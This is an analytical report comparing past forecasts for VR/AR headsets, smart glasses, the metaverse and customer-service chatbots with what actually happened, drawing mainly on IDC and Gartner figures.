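IDC moved its forecast of a headset rebound to 2024. *Mixed and Extended Reality Headsets to Drive Strong Growth Through 2028* (IDC, 2024) moved it to 2025, and IDC's March 2025 release moved it to 2026. That release also reported that shipments had grown 10% in 2024 (IDC, 2025). IDC's most recent forecast is 2027, given in *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*, which covers the second quarter of 2026.

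| Forecast published | Expected growth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 46.9% in 2022 | Fell 20.9% |
| December 2022 | 31.5% in 2023 | Fell 23.5% |
| December 2023 | 46.4% in 2024 | Grew 10% |
| March 2024 | 44.2% in 2024 | Grew 10% |
| September 2024 | 41.4% in 2025 | Fell by roughly a quarter |
| March 2025 | 87% in 2026 | 9.5% growth now expected |
| After the second quarter of 2026 | 78.6% in 2027 | Open |

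Makers shipped an estimated 5.7 million headsets in 2025, down from 7.4 million in 2024. The 2025 estimate is calculated from a forecast that shipments would rise 9.5% to about 6.2 million in 2026. For 2024, IDC's March forecast of 9.7 million was 1.3 times the actual number, while its September forecast of 6.7 million was slightly too low, at 0.9 times the actual number.

Seven of IDC's March releases, for 2018 to 2020 and 2022 to 2025, state or imply a forecast of headset shipments for the year in progress. The geometric mean of the ratio of forecast to actual shipments is 1.5, so IDC was typically 50% too high with less than ten months to go. Assuming that each year's shipments would equal the previous year's gives a mean of about 1.2, and this assumption was closer than IDC's forecast in every year except 2025, when IDC forecast a fall. (The outcome for 2018, 5.9 million, comes from ICTbusiness'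 *AR/VR Headsets Return to Growth in the First Quarter*.)

IDC blamed the misses on weak economies, rising prices and late product launches, and in 2026 on expensive memory chips, which led Meta to raise its headset prices. Each explanation is plausible, but similar problems arose nearly every year, and the forecasts made too little allowance for them. Meta had 78% of the market in 2021 and 75% in 2024, so the forecasts also depended largely on predicting its prices and launch dates. General excitement is a less convincing explanation, because in March 2022 IDC's Tom Mainelli dismissed the "frothy" talk about the metaverse as unlikely to affect headset sales soon, in the same release that forecast growth of 46.9%.

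### Forecasts about companies and workers

IDC expected much of the growth to come from employers. In a December 2017 release, it forecast that businesses would take 12.6 million VR and 15.6 million AR headsets in 2021. That total of 28.2 million is two and a half times the number that makers shipped to all customers that year. In 2019, IDC expected businesses to take about two-thirds of the 68.6 million headsets it forecast for 2023. Its more modest forecast of September 2022 has been more accurate. It projected 4.1 million AR headsets for 2026 (IDC, 2022), and it now expects 3 million glasses with displays, although many of those go to consumers.

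Gartner's *25 Percent of Customer Service Operations Will Use Virtual Customer Assistants* (2018) predicted that by 2020 immersive systems would be "evaluated and adopted" in 20% of large enterprises. This is impossible to judge because there is no matching count of enterprises, and it is unclear whether a company that tried two headsets in one department had adopted them. Gartner's examples of immersive technology also included Snapchat filters, which need only a phone. The prediction could be true despite the poor sales. If 100 of the world's 500 largest companies had each bought 1,000 headsets in 2020, they would have accounted for less than 2% of shipments.

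Forrester forecast that 14.4 million US workers would use smart glasses in 2025, up from 400,000 in 2016. Its report, *How Enterprise Smart Glasses Will Drive Workforce Enablement* (2016), costs $1,495 and the free summary contains no numbers, so the public knows these figures second-hand, from a text that Ogilvy reproduces. The 2016 figures look odd, because the same text puts large companies' spending on smart glasses that year at $6 million, which would be $15 for each of the 400,000 workers, and IDC counted only 100,000 AR headsets shipped worldwide in 2016.

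IDC's figures suggest that makers shipped between 3 and 4 million AR headsets and display glasses worldwide from 2021 to 2025. Even if each had gone to a different American worker, Forrester's forecast would have been about four times too high. Forrester itself wrote in *Meta Connect 2025* that smart glasses remained "niche".

ABI Research, which also sells technology forecasts, predicted in *5G, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi key to Value Proposition for Industrial Smart Glasses* that 25 million smart glasses would be in use in manufacturing alone by 2026. That forecast is also inconsistent with IDC's shipment figures. Kiplinger's *Business Is Driving the Smart Glasses Boom* reports another ABI forecast, that makers would ship 25 million smart glasses to business users in 2027. That date has not passed, but even if the surge IDC expects arrives that year, makers would ship only about 11 million headsets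 and display glasses to all buyers.

### Estimates of the money

Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016) announced an $80 billion market by 2025, roughly the size of the desktop computer market at the time. The full analysis by Goldman Sachs was more careful, with three scenarios:

| Scenario for 2025 | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated uptake | $110 billion | $72 billion |
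| Base case | $45 billion | $35 billion |
| Delayed uptake | $15 billion | $8 billion |

Goldman considered its base case cautious because it assumed much slower adoption than for smartphones or tablets. That case included 125 million headsets a year by 2025, about 22 times the actual number. IDC's prices and volumes imply hardware sales of about $4 billion in 2026, so even Goldman's slowest scenario was nearly four times too high. The software forecasts were closer, as IDC's *From Gaming to Gaining* (2025) puts spending on apps, services and related technologies at nearly $12 billion for 2025. That is between Goldman's slow and base cases, though the categories do not match exactly. Publishing a range was good practice, but Goldman's did not extend low enough, and the public summary gave only the middle figure.

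Deloitte published a restrained forecast the same year, calling VR a "billion dollar niche" and predicting about $700 million of hardware sales in 2016, mostly for video games. IDC later estimated that year's VR headset revenue at $2.1 billion, so Deloitte's forecast was too low, at least if phone viewers are counted. Deloitte had an easier task than Goldman because it was forecasting one year ahead instead of nine, but its view that core gamers would do most of the spending describes the market better than many later forecasts do.

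PwC's *Seeing is believing* (2019) estimated that VR and AR could add $1.5 trillion to the world economy by 2030 and "enhance" 23,360,639 jobs. PwC's economists interviewed specialists about possible uses, estimated how much each would raise productivity, and put the results into a model of the world economy. In the methodology note, PwC describes the result as a scenario that holds if uptake and quality "develop as expected". It is therefore closer to an estimate of potential than to a forecast, and 2030 has not arrived. The inputs included forecasts from ABI Research, so PwC's estimate is not independent evidence that adoption would be fast.

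PwC also put the contribution in 2025 at $476 billion. Spending on headsets and their software that year was perhaps $16 billion, so each dollar would have had to produce about $30 of output. PwC's total also includes AR on ordinary phones, so a strict test is impossible, but the figure is hard to believe. PwC's press release, *Virtual and augmented reality could deliver a £1.4trillion boost* (2019), worded the scenario even more like a forecast, saying that the US "will see" its share of the gain, although the notes at the end state the condition.

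### HoloLens and the US Army

Microsoft's HoloLens, an augmented reality headset introduced in 2015 and aimed largely at businesses, was the best-known workplace product. *HoloLens to Be Discontinued in 2027* (Foley, 2024) reports that Microsoft had stopped making it by October 2024 and will end support for the second version on 31 December 2027. Microsoft now plans to rely partly on other companies' headsets, such as Meta's Quest.

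The US Army was to be by far the largest customer for Microsoft's HoloLens. The Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* describes a contract the Army gave Microsoft in November 2018, worth up to $22 billion over ten years, for a military version of the headset. IVAS would show soldiers maps, targets and night vision. The Army spent about $1.8 billion, or 8% of the ceiling, and received nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, but it will not issue any of them to soldiers in the field.

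The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that soldiers had difficulty wearing the Army's IVAS headsets and that the headsets performed no better than existing equipment (Army Times, 2026). In *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*, an Army spokesperson told Nieberg (2026) that a third version had fixed many of the problems with reliability and low light but was too expensive to produce in large numbers. Soldiers did use some IVAS headsets on patrols at the Mexican border.

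The Army is still pursuing the concept. In April 2025 it transferred the contract to the defence company Anduril, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported that the Army would not test, produce or field any further version of IVAS. Meta joined Anduril's work on military headsets a month later (Bort, 2025). By August 2026 Anduril had supplied the Army with headsets to test for the successor programme (DefenseScoop, 2026).

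### Meta's headsets and training

Meta released the Quest Pro, a mixed reality headset, in autumn 2022. IDC thought businesses might adopt such devices for training and collaboration, but warned that this could take several generations of products. In 2024, shipments to businesses rose 14.9%, faster than the market, and shipments for education rose 69.4% after a push by Meta. But shipments of the whole Quest line fell 42.3% in 2025. *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026) attributes the fall to supply problems and weakening demand outside gaming.

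Some workplace uses have lasted. *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum, IDC Reports* (Llamas and Ubrani, December 2025) predicted that headsets would appeal mainly to gamers and to businesses that use them for design, training and collaboration. In 2020 IDC had named training as a growing use, both for dangerous jobs and for skills such as handling difficult conversations. PwC reported that it had trained more than 1,000 people in VR in one day. AR has had narrower uses, such as inspection. At one maker of tractors and chemical sprayers, workers wearing Google Glass logged quality checks up to 20% faster.

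Headsets suit training because sessions are short, so discomfort matters less than it would over a working day. Short sessions also let employees share headsets, so a company needs few of them. If a company trains 10,000 employees in VR for half an hour twice a year, it needs 10,000 hours of headset use. Ten headsets can provide that if each is used for 1,000 hours a year. A forecaster who assumed one headset for each employee who could benefit, much as early telework forecasters counted information workers, would overestimate sales a thousandfold even if all of those employees took the training.

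### Smart glasses

Smart glasses without a display have sold much faster than at least one forecaster expected. They look like ordinary glasses and contain a camera, speakers and an AI assistant; Meta's Ray-Ban models are the best known. In January 2025, ABI Research's *No-Display AI Smart Glasses Redefine the Future of Wearables* forecast shipments of 15 million in 2030. IDC expects shipments to nearly reach that level in 2026, at 13.6 million, and to rise to 27.3 million in 2030. IDC's forecasting record is a reason for some caution about those numbers, but makers had already shipped about 2.25 million in the first quarter of 2026, 167% more than a year before. The two firms also disagree about shipments in 2024, which ABI put at 679,004 and IDC puts at 2.7 million.

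IDC began adding these glasses to its headline total in September 2025, so it could report growth of 44.4% for 2025 even though headset sales fell sharply. Including them, the total for 2026 would be about 20 million, and the March 2022 forecast of more than 50 million would look two and a half times too high instead of eight times. The count without them is the fairer test because the 2022 forecast was for AR and VR headsets, and these glasses have no display.

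IDC's shipment figures do not measure how many people wear smart glasses for work. Glasses with displays have a clearer use at work, because some people plug them into a computer in place of a monitor. Shipments of these glasses rose 79.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, when they made up 46% of the headset market.

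## The metaverse as a place of work

The metaverse is a shared, persistent virtual space where people meet, work or trade, using a headset or an ordinary screen. Forecasts about it are harder to score than forecasts of headset sales, because there are no shipments to count and forecasters disagreed about what the metaverse included. Gartner predicted in 2007, and again in 2022, that a large share of people would soon be using virtual worlds, and the target years of both predictions have now arrived.

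### Second Life and the forecasts of 2007 and 2008

Second Life is a virtual world that the San Francisco company Linden Lab opened in 2003. Its users move around, build, buy and sell things as avatars, figures that represent them on screen. According to iTnews' *Most web users to have 'second life' by 2011*, Gartner forecast in 2007 that 80% of active internet users and Fortune 500 companies would have a "second life" by the end of 2011, though not necessarily in Second Life.

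About 2.2 billion people used the internet in 2011, so the forecast 80% would have been nearly 1.8 billion. *Using Virtual World Activities for Amputee Rehabilitation* cites a figure close to that from the British research firm KZero, which found 1.77 billion users of virtual worlds in the last quarter of 2011. But KZero counted registered accounts, and one person could open several and never return. Many of the accounts belonged to children. Hypergrid Business' *Virtual world usage accelerates* (2011) gives KZero's figure for 10- to 15-year-olds alone as 652 million.

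According to ArtsJournal's *Second Life Was Hot. So Why Did It Fail?*, Second Life had 27 million registered users in 2011, but only about 1 million logged in each month. Just under 800,000 logged in more than once a month, according to Creative Shed's *First quarter 2011 results for Second Life* (2011). If the same proportion of accounts was active in other virtual worlds, about 66 million people visited one each month, or 3% of internet users. This estimate is rough, because some children's worlds may have had a larger share of active accounts. Still, the forecast could only be right if nearly every account belonged to a different person who used it.

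Even the definition of an "active" user varied. Engadget's *The Virtual Whirl* (2010) explains that Linden Lab counted anyone who spent at least 60 minutes a month in Second Life. In 2011 the company switched to counting everyone who logged in during the month, which Linden Lab's *The Second Life Economy in Q2 2011* describes as closer to the industry standard.

One retelling of the forecast was far more accurate than the original. Writers Write's *Gartner Says 50 Million in Virtual Worlds by 2011* (2007) repeated an estimate by the technology site GigaOm that the prediction amounted to 50 to 60 million people. That is close to the rough figure of 66 million, but far below 80% of the world's internet users, even in 2007.

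IBM and Dell held meetings, sold products and briefed the press in Second Life, according to ITPro's *Virtual worlds a security risk, Gartner warns*. Critics complained that company showrooms were usually empty. Engadget's *Study says 90% of virtual worlds don't last 18 months* (2008) reports that by May 2008 Gartner had concluded that 90% of business ventures into virtual worlds failed within 18 months, mostly because companies cared more about impressive technology than about what users wanted.

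Gartner nevertheless forecast in the same study that 70% of organisations would have set up private virtual worlds by 2012. According to Kotaku's *90% of virtual worlds will fail within 18 months*, Gartner reasoned that internal worlds would have clearer objectives and lower expectations to meet. A month later Gartner (2008) advised technology managers on how to win over business leaders who doubted the benefits. Nobody seems to have counted private virtual worlds in 2012, but the forecast was almost certainly wrong. In 2013 Gartner still placed virtual worlds in the "trough of disillusionment", its name for the stage at which a technology has failed to meet expectations.

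### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

Interest returned in October 2021, when Facebook renamed itself Meta and announced that it would become a metaverse company. That December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted in his year-end letter, *Reasons for optimism after a difficult year*, that most virtual meetings would move to the metaverse within two or three years. People would meet as avatars in a 3D space instead of appearing in a grid of camera images.

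In February 2022, Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026, 25% of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse "for work, shopping, education, social and/or entertainment", and 30% of the world's organisations would have products and services ready for it. Gartner defined the metaverse as a persistent "collective virtual shared space" that people could enter from any device, including a tablet. It expected the metaverse to have its own economy, based on digital currencies and NFTs (tokens that record who owns a digital item). Companies would not need to build their own virtual offices, because the metaverse would provide the framework.

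Citi's *Metaverse and Money* (March 2022) put the metaverse's total addressable market in 2030 at $8 trillion to $13 trillion. McKinsey's *Value Creation in the Metaverse* (June 2022) estimated that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion of value by the same year. Citi's figure is an estimate of what sellers could earn if every likely customer bought, while McKinsey's is an upper limit.

In January 2022, 35% of the 324 consumers Gartner surveyed had never heard of the metaverse, and only 6% were confident that they understood it, according to Campus Technology's *By 2026, 1 in 4 People Will Spend at Least 1 Hour*. Journalists also altered Gartner's forecast when they repeated it. The World Economic Forum's *We could be spending an hour a day in the metaverse* called the forecast a "study" and said people would wear headsets to enter the metaverse. Gartner's definition did not require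 a headset, so this version of the forecast was much harder to fulfil than the original.

### Scoring the 25%

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so 25% is roughly 2.1 billion. At an hour or more each, they would spend at least 2.1 billion hours a day in the metaverse.

Gartner expected activities that took place in separate environments to move "eventually" into a single one. No such environment exists, so on the strictest reading the share of people who spend an hour a day in it is zero. A slightly looser reading would count any virtual world that people enter with a headset. Makers will have shipped about 46 million headsets from the start of 2021 to the end of 2026. If a different person used each one for an hour every day, the share would be 0.6%. The real share is certainly far smaller, since many owners only play games alone or have stopped using their headsets. In October 2022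 The Wall Street Journal reported that Horizon Worlds, Meta's social world for its headsets, had fewer than 200,000 users a month.

Gartner's own definition is broader, and the online games platform Roblox fits much of it. Roblox is shared and persistent, works on phones and computers as well as headsets, and has its own currency. Takahashi (2026), in *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%*, reports that it averaged 138 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, down from 152 million a year earlier. Only daily users can spend an hour a day on Roblox, so at most 1.7% of the world's people do.

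Hours of use provide a check that does not depend on how Roblox counts its users. *Roblox* (TSOH Investment Research, 2026) puts total use at about 135 billion hours over a year, or 370 million a day. On an average day, then, at most 370 million people, or 4.5% of the world's population, could have spent an hour or more on Roblox.

Fortnite, an online shooting game that has also hosted concerts, has fewer users than Roblox. Its maker, Epic Games, announced that 44.7 million people played for a total of 102 million hours on its record day in November 2023. Adding that record to Roblox's average gives about 183 million people, assuming that nobody used both.

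| What counts as the metaverse | Most people who could qualify | Share of world population | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single shared environment | None | 0% | Cannot be calculated |
| Any virtual world entered by headset | 46 million | 0.6% | At least 45 |
| Roblox | 138 million | 1.7% | At least 15 |
| Roblox and Fortnite | 183 million | 2.2% | At least 11 |
| Meta's ordinary apps, such as Facebook and WhatsApp | 3.64 billion | 44% | At least 0.6 |

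Other games would raise the total, but reaching 2.1 billion would take fifteen platforms as large as Roblox, with no users in common. Counting the players of every video game might come close, but that would include solitary phone puzzles, which are not shared spaces, and Gartner said in 2007 that virtual worlds "are not games".

Only the last reading in the table, which counts Meta's ordinary apps as the metaverse, could clearly make Gartner's forecast correct. Some 3.64 billion people use those apps each day, many of them probably for an hour. But about 2.8 billion already used them daily at the end of 2021, so on this reading the forecast had probably come true before Gartner published it, and clients learned nothing about the future from it. The forecast is wrong on every reading that would have made it informative.

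Gartner's forecast was closer for American teenagers. Roblox's chief executive, David Baszucki, told shareholders that about 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use the platform every day, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). Not all of them stay for an hour, but average use is well over two hours a day, so the share who stay that long may not be far below the forecast 25%. Gartner was also right that virtual worlds would grow. Roblox's daily users rose 69% in the year to the end of 2025, to 144 million, according to GamesBeat's *Roblox stock rises 20% after earnings*. Two hit games drove much of that growth, and the number of daily users fell in 2026.

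Gartner's forecast mentioned work, but its "and/or" wording meant that entertainment alone could satisfy it. People on Roblox and Fortnite were playing, so almost none of them would have counted if the forecast had required an hour a day of work.

The second prediction, that 30% of organisations would have products and services "ready for metaverse", cannot be judged as written because Gartner did not define "ready" and nobody counts such products. A bank might qualify because its website opens in a headset's browser. If "ready" means selling something designed for use in a virtual world, the prediction is very probably wrong, because most of the world's organisations are small firms such as shops, farms and workshops.

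### What happened to virtual offices

Meta launched Horizon Workrooms, its virtual office, during the pandemic. People wearing headsets sat around a virtual table as cartoon avatars and could see their real computer screens and draw on shared whiteboards. A meeting could hold 50 people, but no more than 16 in headsets, according to Road to VR's *Meta is Deleting ‘Horizon Workrooms’ Next Month as Metaverse Ambitions Cool* (2026). The others joined by ordinary video call.

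Meta closed Workrooms on 16 February 2026 and deleted the app's data. It directed customers to other companies' apps, including Microsoft's and Zoom's. It was due to stop selling headsets and headset management services to businesses on 20 February, according to Windows Report's *Meta to Shut Down Horizon Workrooms as Company Scales Back Metaverse Plans*. The analyst firm Constellation Research concluded in *Meta cuts Horizon Workrooms* that meetings in the metaverse "just didn't happen".

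Microsoft's equivalent was Mesh, which let people meet as avatars in 3D rooms from a headset or a computer. In May 2025 Microsoft told customers that Mesh would "evolve", and explained a month later that this meant retiring it (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). On 1 December 2025 Microsoft withdrew the Mesh apps and website, along with the 3D view in ordinary meetings on Teams, its video-calling and chat software.

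Microsoft kept immersive events, a feature that organisers schedule through the Teams calendar. Campus Technology's *Teams Gains 3D Meeting Capability as Microsoft Retires Mesh Platform* (2025) describes avatar gatherings on Windows, Mac or Meta's Quest headsets, with templates for company meetings and training. Microsoft recommends them for occasions such as staff assemblies, product showcases and employee inductions. A company might hold a few of these a year, whereas Gates wrongly predicted that avatars would take over most virtual meetings by the end of 2024 at the latest. Microsoft dropped its closest product to that prediction, the 3D view in ordinary Teams meetings.

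Virtual meetings failed to spread despite years of investment by Meta, one of the world's richest companies. Reality Labs, its division for headsets, smart glasses and virtual worlds, lost about $77 billion from 2021 to 2025, according to Meta's annual results. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the division lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, which means it spent more than $10 for every dollar it took in. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026. Much of the spending is on devices and research, so these losses are not the cost of virtual offices alone.

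The growth of telework is another reason to doubt that better funding would have been enough. Far more people were meeting remotely in 2022 than in 2019, which should have helped virtual offices, but they could already make video calls on their own laptops. A virtual office had to be enough of an improvement on those calls to justify buying a headset and wearing it through a meeting. Everyone invited also had to agree to use it, because a virtual meeting loses much of its effect when half the group appear on camera instead of as avatars.

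### Gartner's cautions

Gartner's advice has held up better than its numerical forecasts. In 2007 it told companies to experiment with virtual worlds but limit their spending, and a company that did so would have lost little. The Media Leader's *80% Of Active Internet Users To Have Virtual Lives* quotes the analyst Steve Prentice warning companies not to expect profitable business in most virtual worlds within three years. Prentice also expected corporate use to lag well behind individual use.

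In 2022 Gartner called adoption "nascent and fragmented" and warned organisations against investing heavily in any particular metaverse. The analyst Marty Resnick said it was too early to know which investments would last, but that product managers should learn, explore and prepare. Campus Technology reported part of this warning, but the World Economic Forum's article left it out.

The cautions were sound advice, but they did not soften the forecast. Gartner was unsure which metaverse would succeed, but stated without qualification that a quarter of people would spend an hour a day in one. A client who believed that number had good reason to spend heavily despite the warning, since 2.1 billion customers would justify some wasted investment. Gartner could have made the forecast consistent with its cautions by giving the 25% a probability. It had some experience to draw on, as its forecasts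 of 80% by 2011 and 70% by 2012 had both been far too high.

### Forecasts dated 2030

The Citi and McKinsey estimates are for 2030, so they cannot yet be judged, and both were worded as what "could" happen. In the third quarter of 2026, Roblox had revenue of $1.57 billion and Reality Labs had $443 million, a combined rate of about $8 billion a year. To reach McKinsey's $5 trillion in 2030, that sum would have to grow fivefold every year for four years. The two companies are not the whole market, but even if the total is ten times larger, it would have to nearly triple every year.

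The estimates could still look accurate under a broad definition of the metaverse. McKinsey expected online shopping to contribute $2 trillion to $2.6 trillion, the largest part of its total. If the metaverse includes a shop that shows a sofa in 3D on a customer's phone, a large share of ordinary online sales might qualify by 2030. Counting unused accounts once made the forecast about second lives seem correct in a similar way. A fairer test would count only the devices people use to enter a shared virtual world and the purchases they make inside it.

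By that test, the estimates are very unlikely to come true. Roblox expects its bookings, the amount customers spend on the platform, to be 10 to 15% lower in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Meta plans to narrow Reality Labs' loss to about $15 billion in 2027.

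## Chatbots in customer service

A customer-service chatbot answers customers' questions in ordinary language, by text or voice. Anyone with a phone can use one, whereas a virtual office needed a headset. Chatbots could also save companies money. Gartner (2019) estimated that a contact with a person by phone, live chat or email cost $8.01 on average, compared with about $0.10 for a visit to a company's website or app. Gartner has forecast since at least 2011 that customers would soon need much less help from people. Most of the data on how these forecasts turned out also comes from Gartner, which surveys customers regularly.

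### Having a chatbot, using one and solving a problem

Forecasts about chatbots can refer to the share of companies that have a chatbot, the share of service contacts in which customers use one, or the share of problems that customers solve without a person. These shares differ widely. Outsource Accelerator's *AI not replacing customer service jobs* reports that 74% of organisations used AI for at least one purpose in customer service in autumn 2025, although some of those uses may involve only staff. A few months later, Gartner (2026) found that only 7% of customers had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact, compared with 8% three years earlier (Gartner, 2023).

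Few customers solve their problems without help from a person. In 2019, 9% told Gartner they had resolved their issue completely through self-service, which includes websites and apps as well as chatbots. Gartner (2024) found that the share was 14% in December 2023, although 73% of customers had tried self-service at some point. Even among issues that customers called "very simple", only 36% were resolved completely through self-service.

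Customer service leaders give a much higher figure, putting their own self-service resolution rate at 41% on average (Rendelman and McIntosh, 2024, *What Successful Organizations Get Right About Self-Service*). One likely reason for the gap is that a company can't easily tell whether a customer who closes a chat window has found an answer or given up.

Chatbots also handle some problems better than others. In Gartner's 2023 results, customers who used one resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Yet customers were only 2% more likely to use a chatbot for a return than for a billing dispute. Gartner surveyed 497 people. If 8% of them had used a chatbot, that is only about 40 people, so the rates for particular problems are rough.

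### The 85% claim

Gartner's best-known chatbot forecast was that by 2020 customers would manage 85% of their relationship with a company without interacting with a human. The blogger Craig Bailey traced it to a brochure for a Gartner event in 2011. The event was probably the Los Angeles conference that CMO Council's *Gartner Customer 360 Summit 2011* advertises for 30 March to 1 April that year, but this is unconfirmed. The brochure was an advertisement, and the marketers who quote the figure cite no research behind it.

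The wording of Gartner's forecast had changed by early May 2011. The Mighty Copywriter's *In the Year 2020* (2011) said that corporate buyers would manage 85% of their supplier relationships without ever dealing with a salesperson. It concluded that online content would soon be the only way to reach nearly nine out of ten potential customers. Gartner's 85% was a share of each customer's dealings with a company, but the blog treated it as a share of customers.

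Companies that sold self-service kept repeating the forecast. TTEC's *To Bot or Not to Bot*, an e-book from a company that runs contact centres, opens by stating it as fact and adds that the percentage will only rise. Subramaniam (2017), in *6 best practices for thriving in the 'post-human' customer service age*, wrote that Gartner had "recently stated" it, though the brochure had appeared six years earlier. Subramaniam was head of marketing at eGain, which sells software for answering customers' questions. The same article contains evidence against the forecast. When eGain's testers searched shopping sites for a non-stick saucepan without Teflon, they got scores of pans with Teflon.

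The trade magazine ISHN changed "relationship" to "interactions". In 2018 Digital Leadership Associates quoted an article that called the prophecy "almost true".

Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as a customer's relationship with a company. If every contact counts, the forecast was right but gave companies no new information. A bank customer who checks a balance in the app 200 times a year and phones twice makes about 99% of those contacts without a human, and the same was probably true of many online banking customers before 2011. If only problems that need solving count, the forecast was 76 percentage points too high, given the 9% found in 2019. Vendors used the forecast in this second sense, as a reason to buy better tools for answering questions.

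### Forecasts for 2017 and 2020

Gartner (2015) estimated that nearly 60% of customer service interactions needed a person in 2014, and predicted that this would fall to a third by 2017. Nobody seems to have measured the same share in 2017. A 2019 survey found that only 9% of customers had resolved their issue entirely by self-service, but this does not refute the forecast, which counted interactions, because one issue can involve several.

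Suppose that 100 customers each have a problem. Nine solve it in one visit to the company's website, and the other 91 visit the website twice and then phone. Of the 282 interactions, 91 (32%) involve a person. Gartner's forecast could therefore have been right even if nine customers in ten still needed to speak to a person. A company that had cut its staff by almost half because of the forecast would have been in serious difficulty, because those 91 customers would still be phoning. In 2019 Gartner reported that live call volumes were not falling.

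The 2015 release also predicted that internet-connected devices would start 5% of service cases by 2018, up from 0.02% in 2014. Gartner (2023) predicted that "machine customers", meaning devices and software that contact companies for their owners, would make 20% of incoming contacts by 2026. No count of such contacts seems to exist, but the 2023 forecast looks far too high by Gartner's own figures. Gartner expected smart products to make 100 million service requests by 2024. If the world's roughly 17 million human agents each handle 5,000 contacts a year, those requests would be about 0.1% of the total. Smart products are only one kind of machine customer, but the other kinds would have had to grow extraordinarily fast to bring the share to 20% two years later.

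In February 2018, Gartner (2018) forecast that 25% of customer service operations would integrate chatbots or virtual assistants "across engagement channels" by 2020, up from less than 2% in 2017. At the same event, a Gartner manager said that more than half of organisations had already invested in them. Both statements can be true only if the 2% figure excludes companies that were still building a chatbot or had put one in a single channel. If those companies are counted, the forecast may already have been met when Gartner made it. There is no comparable 2020 figure for testing it under the stricter definition.

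The press turned this into a forecast about customers, as in Netimperative's *Chatbots to handle 25% of all customer service operations by 2020* (2018). That version was wrong, since in 2022 only 8% of customers had used a chatbot in their latest customer service contact. Gartner had encouraged high hopes by reporting that organisations saw calls, chats and emails fall by "up to 70 percent" after installing an assistant. That was the best case, but companies need the average to plan staffing.

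### The $80 billion forecast

In August 2022, Gartner (2022) forecast that conversational AI, meaning chatbots and their voice equivalents, would reduce the labour costs of contact centre agents by $80 billion in 2026. Gartner estimated that the world had 17 million agents and that AI was automating 1.6% of their interactions, and it expected the share to reach 10% in 2026. The release did not give the average cost of an agent, but the other numbers imply one. If automating 10% of interactions saves 10% of agents' work, then:

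cost per agent = $80 billion ÷ (17 million × 10%) ≈ $47,000 a year

The result depends on what Gartner counted as an automated interaction. AI can also handle part of a call by asking for the customer's name, policy number and reason for calling, which Gartner said could save up to a third of the agent's time.

| Assumption | Work saved, in full-time agents | Implied yearly cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
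| AI handles 10% of interactions completely | 1.7 million | $47,000 |
| Only the increase from 1.6% to 10% counts | 1.4 million | $56,000 |
| AI handles a third of each call in that 10%, and none of the rest | 0.6 million | $141,000 |
| AI handles 10% completely and a third of every other call | 6.8 million | $12,000 |

A cost of $47,000 is plausible for an agent in a rich country but too high for a world average. Gartner (2026) indicates that many offshore agents who serve consumers cost less than $3 for each problem they resolve. At that rate, an agent who resolves 30 problems a day, 230 days a year, would cost less than about $21,000. The easiest contacts to automate are likely to be the shortest. If they take half as long as the average contact, automating 10% of all contacts saves only 5% of the work, and the implied cost per agent doubles to $94,000.

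Partly automated calls could close the gap. If an average agent costs $25,000, fully automating 10% of interactions saves $42.5 billion. To save the remaining $37.5 billion, companies would have to partly automate about 29% of the other calls and save the full third of the agent's time on each. That is possible, but a much larger change than the press release's "one in 10".

The forecast also implied that the 1.6% of interactions AI already handled in 2022 would have saved about $13 billion that year, at $47,000 per agent. That is more than six times the $2 billion that Gartner expected companies to spend on the technology. Such returns would have given companies a strong reason to buy quickly, yet Gartner expected only "measured adoption" for two years because the systems were complex and expensive to set up. Its analyst Daniel O'Connell told CIO Dive that customer data was "all over the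 place", sometimes in old databases that were hard to reach, and that automation was very difficult in complex fields such as healthcare.

### What customers used in 2026

In a Gartner survey of 3,566 consumers and business buyers in February and March 2026, 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact. This is the best available check on Gartner's forecast that AI would automate 10% of interactions. Some of the 7% will have needed a person afterwards, so AI probably handled a smaller share completely. But customers may not count an automated identity check at the start of a phone call as using a digital assistant. The forecast was probably too high unless Gartner meant to include such calls.

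Forty-nine percent of customers said they would have accepted help from a company chatbot had one been available, so a forecast based on stated willingness would have been seven times the actual use. Some of the gap must come from companies that offered no chatbot. Gartner analyst Eric Keller attributed much of the rest to people who have found chatbots unhelpful and choose another way to get help when they have a real problem. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Keller advised companies to allow for this gap when they estimate how many customers will use a chatbot.

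Customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside generative AI tool as the company's chatbot (Gartner, 2026), so they were not avoiding AI in general. This ratio implies that roughly a fifth had used an outside tool, a share that had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022. In a third release from the survey, Gartner (2026) reports that 50% of customers found service easier when companies used generative AI, but 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person.

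Gartner (2019) predicted something like this in May 2019, before generative AI was widely available. It forecast that personal technologies would become customers' preferred route by 2030 and that self-service would involve "both customers and their bots". The wording is loose and 2030 has not arrived, but the direction was right. Customers' use of outside AI tools also makes the $80 billion forecast harder to judge, because Gartner counted only savings from companies' own systems. When an outside tool solves a customer's problem, the company may save the cost of a call without having installed anything.

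### What companies have saved

Nobody seems to have published a worldwide total for 2026, so the $80 billion can only be checked indirectly. In autumn 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders and found that 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI. If the companies that made these cuts were of average size and no others saved anything, each would have had to cut half its agents to save 10% of the world's agent labour. A few companies have come close. Salesforce, a software company that sells AI agents, reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to CX Dive.

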